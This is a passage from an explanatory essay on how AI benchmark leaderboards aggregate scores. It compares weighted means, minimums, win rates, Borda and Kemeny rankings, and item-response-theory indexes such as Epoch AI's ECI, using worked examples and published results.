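| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for a maintainer to accept the result | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a computer | 10% |
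| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks in the same way | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard questions | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions correctly (10%) and avoid making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult questions that test knowledge or reasoning | 10% |

Most of these scores are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which reflects how models do in head-to-head comparisons. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a rating of 1812, which becomes 65.6 out of 100 and, at the published weight of 15%, adds 9.8 points to its index. The divisor acts as a hidden weight, because dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of any rating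 difference within the limits without changing the published weight.

The choice of questions can also change how much a task influences the ranking. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index drops the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Suppose two models both solve all 30 of the dropped problems, but one solves 28 of the remaining 40 and the other solves 24. They would be 5.7 points apart on the full set, but they are 10 points apart on the remaining 40. Dropping the easy problems is a sensible way to separate strong models, but it gives CritPt 1.75 times as much influence on their order as the full set would have at the same weight.

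Only four months earlier, version 4.1 looked quite different. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced it in June as a shift towards agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task.

| Category | Version 4.1, June 2026 | Version 5, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, later renamed knowledge work | 34%: GDPval-AA v2 (20), τ³-Bench Banking (14) | 25%: AA-Briefcase (15), AutomationBench-AA (5), GDP.pdf (5) |
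| Coding | 24%: Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16), SciCode (8) | 25%: FrontierCode 2.0 (15), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10) |
| Science | 24%: Humanity's Last Exam (12), GPQA (6), CritPt (6) | 25%: Terminal-Bench-Science (15), CritPt v2 (10) |
| General | 18%: AA-Omniscience (12), AA-LCR, on long documents (6) | 25%: AA-Omniscience v1.1 (15), HLE-Diamond (10) |

Version 5 kept no test from version 4.1 unchanged. The combined share of tests in which the model mainly works as an agent rose from 50% to 60%. The old agents category's share fell from 34% to 25%, but coding and science came to include more agentic work.

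Artificial Analysis gives three main reasons for changing its index. It wants the index to reflect how people use models for real work, and it wants tests that still separate the best models, so it dropped IFBench in June and GPQA in September. It also wants the index to be harder to game. In version 4.2, it doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, partly by adding AA-Briefcase and partly by giving more weight to AA-Omniscience and CritPt (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The share is 60% in version 5.

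These reasons explain the direction of the changes, but not why AA-Briefcase should count three times as much as AutomationBench-AA, or why the four categories should have equal weight. Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on where the operator draws the lines between categories. For example, GDP.pdf's weight fell from 10% to 5% when version 5 moved it from the general category to knowledge work. No fixed set of weights will suit every user, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* also offers tools for choosing a model by one's own priorities and building a custom test.

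Even a fairly large change in the weights can have a small effect on the aggregate scores. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving 5% of the total weight from the first test to the second would reduce its lead by only 0.4 points. That could still change the order, because the published scores are rounded and the real lead may be well under a point.

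Changing the weights of whole categories can also have a modest effect on the total. Raschka (2026), whose online gallery of model designs includes the index, gives Mistral Large 4 category scores of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. Equal weights give a total of 26.0 or 26.1, depending on rounding, while the category weights from version 4.1 would give 27.2. The category scores differ much more than the two totals do, so a company that wanted help with office work would learn more from the 40.6 in knowledge work than from either total.

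### How scores move between versions

Changing the tests has a far larger effect than changing the weights. According to VentureBeat, the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced version 3. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led version 5 in October with 58. The newer model scored lower mainly because the tests had become harder, so comparing the two scores directly would be misleading. Raschka therefore records the version and date with each score, and warns that differences between versions can reflect the tests as well as the models.

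A new version can also change the distance between models. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets others download it, was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. In version 5 that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46, though its developer had not yet released the weights. Kimi scored 37 on HLE-Diamond and 34 on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 and 59. Multiplying those gaps by the tests' weights in the index gives 3.1 and 3.75 points, so these two tests make up a quarter of the index but account for more than half of the 12-point gap. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The new tests may well have revealed a weakness that the old ones missed, but the wider gap doesn't show that open-weight models suddenly fell behind in October.

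Even minor updates can change the ranking when the leaders' scores are close. Artificial Analysis reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points from the August update to the grading models and the banking test, although most models moved by less than one point. A model's settings affect its score much more. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. The index lists these as separate entries, so its rankings partly reflect how much computation the tester paid for.

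### Ranking by the weakest task

In all of these averages, a good result can offset a bad one. Gilda and Gilda object to this in a July 2026 position paper, *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*. They describe a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. Its mean is a respectable 0.79, but a company that relied on that number might deploy a model that often gets its facts wrong. They propose judging such a model by its lowest score, 0.41.

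Their argument is strongest when one ability is worth little without another. Fluent writing doesn't make up for false content, and a helpful answer is no use if it helps with a crime. They accept that the argument is weaker when abilities are independent, such as English and Spanish. Someone who only needs English has no reason to reject a model for its poor Spanish.

Gilda and Gilda compared the two methods on two HELM leaderboards:

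| | HELM Capabilities | HELM Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 54 |
| Tasks | 5 | 10 |
| Rank correlation between the two methods | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Models in both top fives | 4 | 0 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 21 places |

On HELM Capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth by mean to twelfth by weakest task because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, the test of olympiad mathematics. On HELM Lite, the correlation is slightly higher, yet none of the top five models by mean is in the top five by weakest task. A correlation over 54 models mostly reflects the broad division between strong and weak models, so it can stay high even when the top five are entirely different.

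Gilda and Gilda attribute the disagreement to models being good at different things. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the lowest scores on HELM Lite usually come from translation. HELM Lite measures translation with BLEU, which counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, and even leading models score only about 0.26. Accuracy on its school science questions reaches 0.97. If translation is the lowest score for nearly every model, ranking by the weakest task is almost the same as ranking by translation alone. This also happens in the invented table, where translation is the lowest score for all three models and C ranks first because it translates best. A low score on one metric doesn't necessarily mean a weak ability, so taking the minimum requires comparable scales at least as much as taking the mean does. The comparison on HELM Capabilities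 is more convincing, although Omni-MATH, where the top score is 0.46, has a similar influence there.

Choosing the minimum also ignores all of a model's scores except the lowest, so a model could improve on nine tasks out of ten without changing its aggregate score. Gilda and Gilda recognise this, and treat the minimum as one end of a range of methods that sort each model's scores from best to worst and give each position a weight. Putting all of the weight on the last position gives the minimum, and spreading it evenly gives the mean. An intermediate choice for the invented table would give weights of 1, 2 and 3 to a model's best, middle and worst scores. A would then lead with 41.7, followed by C with 40.8 and B with 39.3. Above all, Gilda and Gilda demand that operators say which method they use and why, with the minimum as the default where safety is at stake.

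Like the minimum, the geometric and harmonic means penalise uneven results, but they also take the stronger scores into account. The geometric mean, which *The Benchmark Lottery* mentions as an alternative, is the nth root of the product of n scores. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For a model that scores 90, 90 and 30, the plain mean is 70.0, the geometric mean 62.4, the harmonic mean 54.0 and the minimum 30.

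*ATLAS* (2026), a suite that tests how models handle long inputs, uses the harmonic mean to combine three category scores. (The paper gives 50.6 as the harmonic mean of 90, 90 and 30, which seems to be a slip.) *ATLAS* also compares all four methods on 26 models. The plain and geometric means ranked the models almost the same as the harmonic mean did, with correlations of at least 0.995. Even the minimum gave correlations of 0.945 and 0.988 at the two input lengths reported.

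*FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well models use tools for long financial tasks, found similar stability among 13 models. Its overall score is a plain mean of nine metrics, three calculated by ordinary software and six judged by a language model. Giving the two groups equal weight raises Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.788 to 0.826, but the resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.974 with the original, as does a ranking by each model's median score. Leaving out one metric at a time left the ranking unchanged in five of nine cases.

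The choice of average therefore matters less on some suites than it does in the invented table. It probably matters little when the scales are similar and the same models tend to do well on every task, as seems to be the case for *ATLAS* and *FinTrace*. It matters much more on a suite like HELM Lite, which combines different metrics and has different leaders on different tasks.

### The case for the mean

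A mean has practical advantages, although many evaluation researchers criticize it. Anyone can calculate it and trace a difference between two models, such as Kimi and Claude, back to particular tests. A mean also keeps the size of each difference, unlike methods that convert scores to ranks, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out.

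A model's mean score also doesn't depend on which other models are ranked. Model A's 50.0 describes how A did on three known tasks, and it stays the same if the operator adds ten models or removes B. This makes a score easier to cite or compare with one from last month, provided the tests haven't changed. HELM Capabilities also uses a mean, unlike earlier HELM rankings. The Artificial Analysis index is only partly independent of other models, because it includes an Elo rating, which comes from comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis deals with this by freezing each model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model.

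Averaging works poorly when some results are missing. If model A had no translation score, averaging its other two scores would give it 65.0, which is higher than its three-task average because translation is its worst task. A suite's operator has to run every model on every task, estimate the missing score, or leave the model out of the ranking.

A mean is also easier to manipulate because it keeps the size of each difference, so a developer who raises one score by 40 points gets credit for all 40. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. They used the results of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks that the Open LLM Leaderboard took from BIG-bench. The median model needed 13 tasks under a plain mean and 22 under mean win rate, which ignores the size of a lead.

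## Ranking by how often a model beats the others

An operator can avoid adding up points altogether by counting wins. On each task, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that score lower than it does. Its mean win rate is the average of these shares over all the tasks:

Mean win rate = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T) / (T × (N − 1))

Here T is the number of tasks, N is the number of models, and w₁ is the number of models that this model beats on the first task. In the invented table, each model has two opponents:

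| | Beaten on the quiz | Beaten in mathematics | Beaten in translation | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Model B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 2 | **4/6 = 0.67** |

C now ranks first, although it had the lowest plain mean of the three. A's 20-point lead over C in mathematics counts no more than B's 2-point lead over A in translation.

HELM Lite used this method because its tasks have different metrics. Liang and colleagues considered a plain average, which is easy to understand and means something by itself, but they thought averaging different metrics was "dubious semantically". A win means the same thing on any metric, even one measured in seconds, like the efficiency scores in HEIM. Tripling the translation scores reversed the order of the plain means in the example, but it does not change the win rates.

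Liang and colleagues also named the method's main disadvantage, that a mean win rate depends on all the models in the comparison. A model with a rate of 0.9 may be excellent, or it may only have been compared with weak models.

### How two weak models change the winner

Suppose the operator adds Model D, which scores 75 on the quiz, 40 in mathematics and 10 in translation, and Model E, which scores 74, 41 and 11. Each model now has four opponents on each task:

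| | Beaten on the quiz | Beaten in mathematics | Beaten in translation | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 3 | **9/12 = 0.75** |
| Model C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Model D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Model E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The two newcomers finish last and second to last, but adding them moves B ahead of C, even though neither B nor C has changed and C still beats B on two of the three tasks. B gains six wins because it beats both newcomers on every task, while C gains only four because both beat it on the quiz.

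This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the order of two models not depend on which other models are listed. Operators add models all the time, so this matters in practice. A developer who owned B could even submit D and E to raise B's rank.

Adding a model to the comparison can reverse the order of two others only if each of them beats the other on at least one task. If one beats the other on every task, then on each task it also beats every model that the other beats, so no addition can reverse their order.

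### The Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda described a voting method in 1781 that produces the same ranking. Each voter ranks the candidates, and with five candidates the top one gets 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. If each task is treated as a voter, a model's points on a task are the number of models it beats there. B's total is therefore 9 and C's is 8, and dividing every total by 12 gives the mean win rates without changing the order.

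Sorting models by their average rank also gives this order, provided every model has a score on every task and the operator treats ties consistently. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note that suites increasingly use the Borda count, and give the example of MTEB, a suite for models that convert text into lists of numbers.

The equivalence is useful because people have studied the faults of voting methods for more than two centuries, and much of what they found applies directly to leaderboards.

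### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has to have some fault of this kind. Applied to a suite, his theorem concerns five conditions:

- The method works for any combination of task rankings, however odd.
- It produces a consistent ranking, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
- If every task places X above Y, the final ranking does too.
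- The final order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders those two models.
- No single task decides the final order regardless of the others.

With at least three models and two tasks, no method can meet all five. Metrics can also replace tasks as voters, for instance when an operator wants to combine accuracy, speed and cost.

The mean win rate fails the fourth condition, as the example of Models D and E showed. An alternative is pairwise majority, which places X above Y if X wins on more tasks than Y does. It meets the fourth condition because it compares two models using only their own results. But it can fail the second condition by producing a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

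Because the plain mean uses the size of each score as well as the order, the theorem doesn't apply to it, and adding a model can't change how the existing models rank against each other. But the mean assumes that a point is worth about the same on every task. An operator therefore has to choose between accepting that assumption and accepting that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included.

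*Inherent Trade-offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) uses Arrow's theorem to analyse multi-task suites. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it highlights a trade-off between how diverse a suite is and how stable its ranking is. The invented table shows why one would expect this. B and C can change places only because the quiz orders them differently from the other two tasks. If every task put the models in the same order, adding a model could not change the order of the others, but then one task would be enough. Testing varied abilities therefore brings some instability, and an operator who removed it by choosing similar tasks would have a worse suite.

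### Cycles and flips in HELM's MMLU results

Gordienko and colleagues looked for both faults in HELM's results on MMLU, which cover 23 models and 57 subjects. They treated the metrics as voters within each subject. HELM records response time and answer length as well as accuracy, and they counted faster and shorter answers as better.

The subject of formal logic gives a clear example of a cycle:

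| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | **0.65** | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | **0.32** | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | **1.00** |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking can place every model above the one it beats on two of the three measures.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The count is high partly because the search was very thorough. A subject counted if a single cycle appeared anywhere across 20 combinations of three metrics, with more than a thousand possible groups of three models. In a separate analysis of smaller groups of three to nine models, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

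For the second fault, they took the 15 most accurate models in each subject and ranked them by Borda count, the average of their ranks on accuracy, time and length. Adding one more model made at least one pair of the original 15 change places in 44 of the 57 subjects. In high-school world history, adding a version of Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's rank on time.

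This test was also fairly strict, because 15 models make 105 pairs and a change in the order of any one pair counted. It gave accuracy only a third of the weight, which few people choosing a model for exam questions would want. The figure of 44 doesn't measure how often HELM's own rankings flipped, because HELM's mean win rate compares models across tasks, not across speed and answer length. But the world history example involved the third-best model on the list, so the problem can also affect models near the top.

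### When a majority ranking works

Arrow's first condition requires a method to cope with every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics aren't that disorderly. Gordienko and colleagues show that pairwise majority meets all of the other conditions if the metrics' rankings have any one of three kinds of structure:

- Single-peaked: the models fit along a line, from small to large for example, so that each metric has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it.
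- Group-separable: any set of models divides into two groups such that each metric places one group entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- Distance-restricted: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two also require an odd number of metrics. Under these conditions there are no cycles, and adding a new model can't reverse the order of two old ones. These guarantees apply only to pairwise majority, so a new model could still reverse the order of two old ones in a ranking by mean win rate.

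To see how often the conditions hold, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 groups of models with 42 sets of metrics. The table gives the share of these combinations in which a condition held for all 57 subjects:

| Condition | All 3,486 combinations | Accuracy metrics only | With time or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
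| Distance-restricted | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

At least one condition held throughout in 46.5% of combinations. The four accuracy metrics are nearly identical, differing only in how much extra text or formatting they allow, so the high figures for accuracy are less impressive than they look. The conditions become much rarer as the list of models grows. With three metrics, the share of individual subjects with a single-peaked structure fell from 92.6% for three models to 22.6% for nine. Random rankings of nine models would almost never have this structure, so it is real, but a leaderboard with 50 models would probably lack it in most subjects.

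Failing the test doesn't rule out a majority ranking, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Gordienko and colleagues therefore suggest checking for cycles directly. If there are any, the operator can look for a model that beats every other model head to head or, if none exists, publish a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on OpenML, a collection of results for older machine-learning methods, using accuracy and two measures of speed. Only 4 of the 80 datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking, another 21 had a method that beat every other, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that left out at least one method.

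A consistent ranking may still be a poor guide to which model to use. The *Beyond Arrow* paper gives the example of three OpenAI models on questions about human aging:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 | 2 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 | 3 |

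These rankings are single-peaked and there is no cycle. But the most accurate model comes last because, on average, it takes a tenth of a second longer and writes about a hundredth of a byte more than a model whose accuracy is 9 percentage points lower. Gordienko and colleagues point out that an operator can give accuracy more votes, which would help here, but choosing the number of votes is the same problem as choosing the weights in an average.

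### The order with the fewest disagreements

The Kemeny consensus is the order of models that disagrees least with the task rankings. An order's disagreement is the number of model pairs that a task ranks the opposite way, summed over all tasks.

In the five-model example, the order C, B, A, E, D differs from the quiz ranking on six pairs of models, from the mathematics ranking on two and from the translation ranking on none, for a total of eight. The order by mean win rate, which puts B ahead of C, has a total of nine. C therefore wins under the Kemeny rule, as it did before D and E were added. Whenever pairwise majority produces a complete ranking without ties, that ranking is the Kemeny consensus.

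*What are the best systems?* (2022) proposes this method for language suites. It cites a proof that the Kemeny rule is the only rule that treats all tasks alike, keeps any order that two parts of the suite agree on, and puts a model first if it beats every other model head to head.

Finding an exact Kemeny ranking can take too much calculation, because five models have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. The GLUE results in the paper cover 105 systems, too many to try every order, and no known shortcut is fast in every case. The paper therefore uses the Borda count as an approximation, so its experiments compare the plain mean with what HELM calls the mean win rate and provide little evidence about exact Kemeny rankings. The approximation can also miss the winner, as it does in the five-model example.

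The change of method had a modest effect on real suites. XTREME here is a suite of language-understanding tasks in many languages.

| Suite | Systems | Rank correlation between Borda count and plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | 0.92 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | 0.91 |
| XTREME | 15 | 0.82 |

The same system came first under both methods on all three suites, but lower rankings differed. On XTREME, the system ranked third by mean score was sixth by Borda count.

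The experiments support ranks more strongly when the set of tasks changes. The researchers drew random subsets of each suite's tasks 100 times and compared each resulting ranking with the one from the full suite. Borda rankings stayed closer to their full-suite version than mean rankings did. An operator who expects to replace a few tests every year might value that. The result is evidence only of consistency, since each method's rankings were compared with that same method's full-suite ranking.

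The paper also ranked systems on single answers, using nine datasets of scores for machine-written text such as summaries and translations. One version ranks the systems on each text, combines those rankings within each metric, and then combines the metrics. Another pools all the rankings at once. These two versions and the plain mean produced three different winners on eight of the nine datasets. An operator who counts wins must therefore also decide whether to count them by task or by question, and on these datasets that decision mattered far more than the choice between the mean and the Borda count did on GLUE.

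### Eight voting rules

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight rules and lets the user pick one. The table uses invented data to show how the rules differ. Its last two columns give the winner before and after D and E are added.

| Rule | How it chooses the winner | A, B and C | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
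| Borda | Most points, falling by 1 with each place | C | B |
| Dowdall | Most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | C | B |
| Threshold | Fewest last places, with ties broken by the next-to-last places | C | B |
| Baldwin | Removes the model with the lowest Borda count, recounts and repeats | C | C |
| Condorcet | Beats every other model head to head | C | C |
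| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins minus losses | C | C |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat in a head-to-head contest | C | C |

Under the last four rules, a model that beats every other model head to head always wins. C is such a model, and adding the newcomers can't change that. When there is no such model, the Condorcet rule produces no winner and the other three rules can disagree.

Rofin and colleagues applied the rules to the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards, which both include a score for people. People ranked 15th on their GLUE list by the plain mean. Plurality and Dowdall moved them to second, because people had the best results on several tasks and these rules reward first places heavily. On SuperGLUE, Copeland, plurality and Dowdall all put people first. The claim that models had overtaken people on these suites therefore depended partly on averaging the scores. I don't think this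 means the average was wrong, since a person who is best at some tasks and well behind on others is hard to place in any single order.

They also measured how sensitive each rule is to new systems. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions, along with the number of tied systems among the 30 on the GLUE list.

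| Rule | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE | Tied systems on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 | 0 |

The Borda count, and so the mean win rate, is among the least stable rules here. Minimax is much more stable, but it leaves most of the GLUE list tied. Copeland looks like the best compromise of the voting rules. It also works when scores are missing, because it can compare two systems on the tasks they share. When Rofin and colleagues deleted scores at random, Copeland's top seven on GLUE and SuperGLUE changed less than the plain mean's did.

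They also suggest using head-to-head contests to check whether any set of task weights would make a given model the winner. On SuperGLUE, such weights exist for 10 of the 22 systems. Google's T5, for example, wins if two of the metrics get half of the weight each and the rest get none. The other 12 systems can't win head-to-head under any weights, but one of them could still have the best weighted average, so a buyer shouldn't rule them out for this reason alone.

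None of the rules removes the need to choose weights. In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues ranked seven small models on performance, efficiency and fairness. DeBERTa had the best average performance, but an ordinary Borda count favoured two compressed models, largely because efficiency had four measures per task and therefore the most votes. Weights of 40% for performance and 30% each for efficiency and fairness put DistilBERT first, while applying the same weights in two stages put ALBERT first.

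### HELM's change to a mean score

In March 2025, HELM Capabilities replaced the mean win rate with the mean of its five test scores, each put on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes the disadvantage that Liang and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. The later HELM leaderboards for long inputs and Arabic also report means.

Stanford CRFM published all the scores for HELM Long Context, so it is possible to compare the two methods on the same results. Counting wins among the 11 models in its table, with a tie as half a win, gives this for the top five by mean score:

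| | Mean score | Rank by mean | Mean win rate | Rank by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and win rate, but GPT-4.1 mini falls from second by mean to fifth by win rate, and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks, by 0.07 on multiple-choice questions about novels and by only 0.007 and 0.001 on two others. GPT-4.1 mini wins the remaining two tasks by 0.04 and 0.09. Maverick's two smallest wins barely affect the mean but count as much as any other win in the win rate.

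The mean score has practical advantages too. Readers can make some sense of a mean without seeing the rest of the table, as with the 0.786 that Stanford CRFM reported for the best open-weight model on HELM Arabic. HELM no longer adds models to its leaderboards, but anyone who runs its software on a new model can place the mean score directly into the old table. With win rates, adding the new model would change every other model's score.

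In exchange, HELM can no longer combine metrics in different units, since a mean of accuracy and seconds would make no sense. This matters less for HELM Capabilities than it would have for HELM Classic, because HELM Capabilities measures only how well models do on its five tests. The rankings are also somewhat easier to manipulate than they were with the win rate.

Replacing the win rate with a mean score also gives up control over how much each task affects the ranking. On HELM Long Context, scores for summarising novels run only from 0.110 to 0.176, because the metric counts overlapping words and even good summaries share few of them with the reference. The gap between the best and worst summarisers therefore adds only 0.013 to the difference in their overall means, compared with 0.064 for the easier of the two tasks on answering questions from documents. A win rate would give summarisation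 as much influence as any other task, but only by counting a gap of 0.001 on 100 summaries as a real win. The mean seems the better choice for this table, mainly because the summarisation metric is too crude to be given equal weight.

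## Estimating one underlying ability from many scores

Averages and win rates summarise the scores that models got. Item response theory instead uses those scores to estimate a model's ability, which nobody can observe directly. Test designers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that the theory assumes a hidden trait, such as knowledge or stress, lies on a continuum, and aims to find each person's position on it from their responses.

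An item is a single question. In a common version of the theory, each item has a difficulty and a discrimination, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve links them to the ability of whoever is answering:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is the discrimination, also called the slope. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. With a slope of 2, a model only one unit above has an 88% chance. A steep item therefore separates models well if their abilities are close to its difficulty, but does little to separate models far above or below it.

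The same formula can describe a whole test, with the expected score in place of the chance of a correct answer. *A benchmark is a sensor* relates the slope of this curve to how much the questions vary in difficulty. If 1,000 questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and the test is very sensitive to differences in ability, but only within a narrow range. Widely varying difficulty makes the slope shallower, so the test covers a wider range less precisely.

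### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose Model P has taken only an easy test, Model Q only a hard one, and Model R both. Both tests have a slope of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Average of available scores | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73 | – | **73** | 1.0 |
| Model R | 82 | 38 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Model Q | – | 50 | 50 | **2.0** |

The abilities can be estimated from the natural logarithm of each score divided by its distance from 100, which equals ability minus difficulty when the slope is 1. For Model R, this is about 1.5 on the easy test and −0.5 on the hard one. R's ability is the same on both, so the hard test must be 2 units harder. If the easy test's difficulty is set to 0, the hard test's difficulty is 2 and R's ability is 1.5. P's 73 on the easy test then gives it an ability of 1.0, and Q's 50 on the hard test gives it an ability of 2.0, equal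 to that test's difficulty. The order by ability is therefore Q, R, P, the reverse of the order by average score.

The comparison between P and Q depends entirely on R. If R's developer had trained it on material very similar to the hard test, R might have scored 62 there. The hard test would then seem only 1 unit harder than the easy one, and Q's estimated ability would fall to about 1.0, the same as P's. With real data, an operator needs many models that have taken several of the same tests, partly to reduce the influence of any one unusual model and partly because the slopes are also unknown.

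Ability estimates are called invariant if they don't depend on which items a person answered. According to the glossary for Stata, a statistical software package, this holds, apart from sampling error, when the formula fits the data exactly. The formula doesn't fit any collection of AI scores exactly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to whole tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, covering about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. The software adjusted every model's ability and every test's difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

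The index now covers 264 models and 59 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs some tests itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, and takes scores for others from public leaderboards. For older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, it uses scores that developers reported. Because developers may publish only flattering results, Epoch AI relies on the other two sources to limit the bias.

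Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing gives 0. It also corrects for known mistakes in a test. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so even a perfect model would have scored well below 100% on them. If a model has several scores on one test, such as from different effort settings, Epoch AI uses only the highest. The Artificial Analysis index lists such settings separately, so the same model can look quite different in the two indexes.

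The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the one above, with the model's ECI as its ability. Two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

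The data don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with an ECI of 160 isn't "7% better" than GPT-5.

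On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index. The software now finds a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope, given the scores, instead of one best value. The published ECI is the average of a model's plausible values, with an interval covering the middle 90% of them. The new version also estimates how noisy each test is, so an erratic test counts for less. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the ends of a curve provide little information about ability.

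### Results in 2026

Epoch AI published these values from data of 1 September 2026, before the change of method:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
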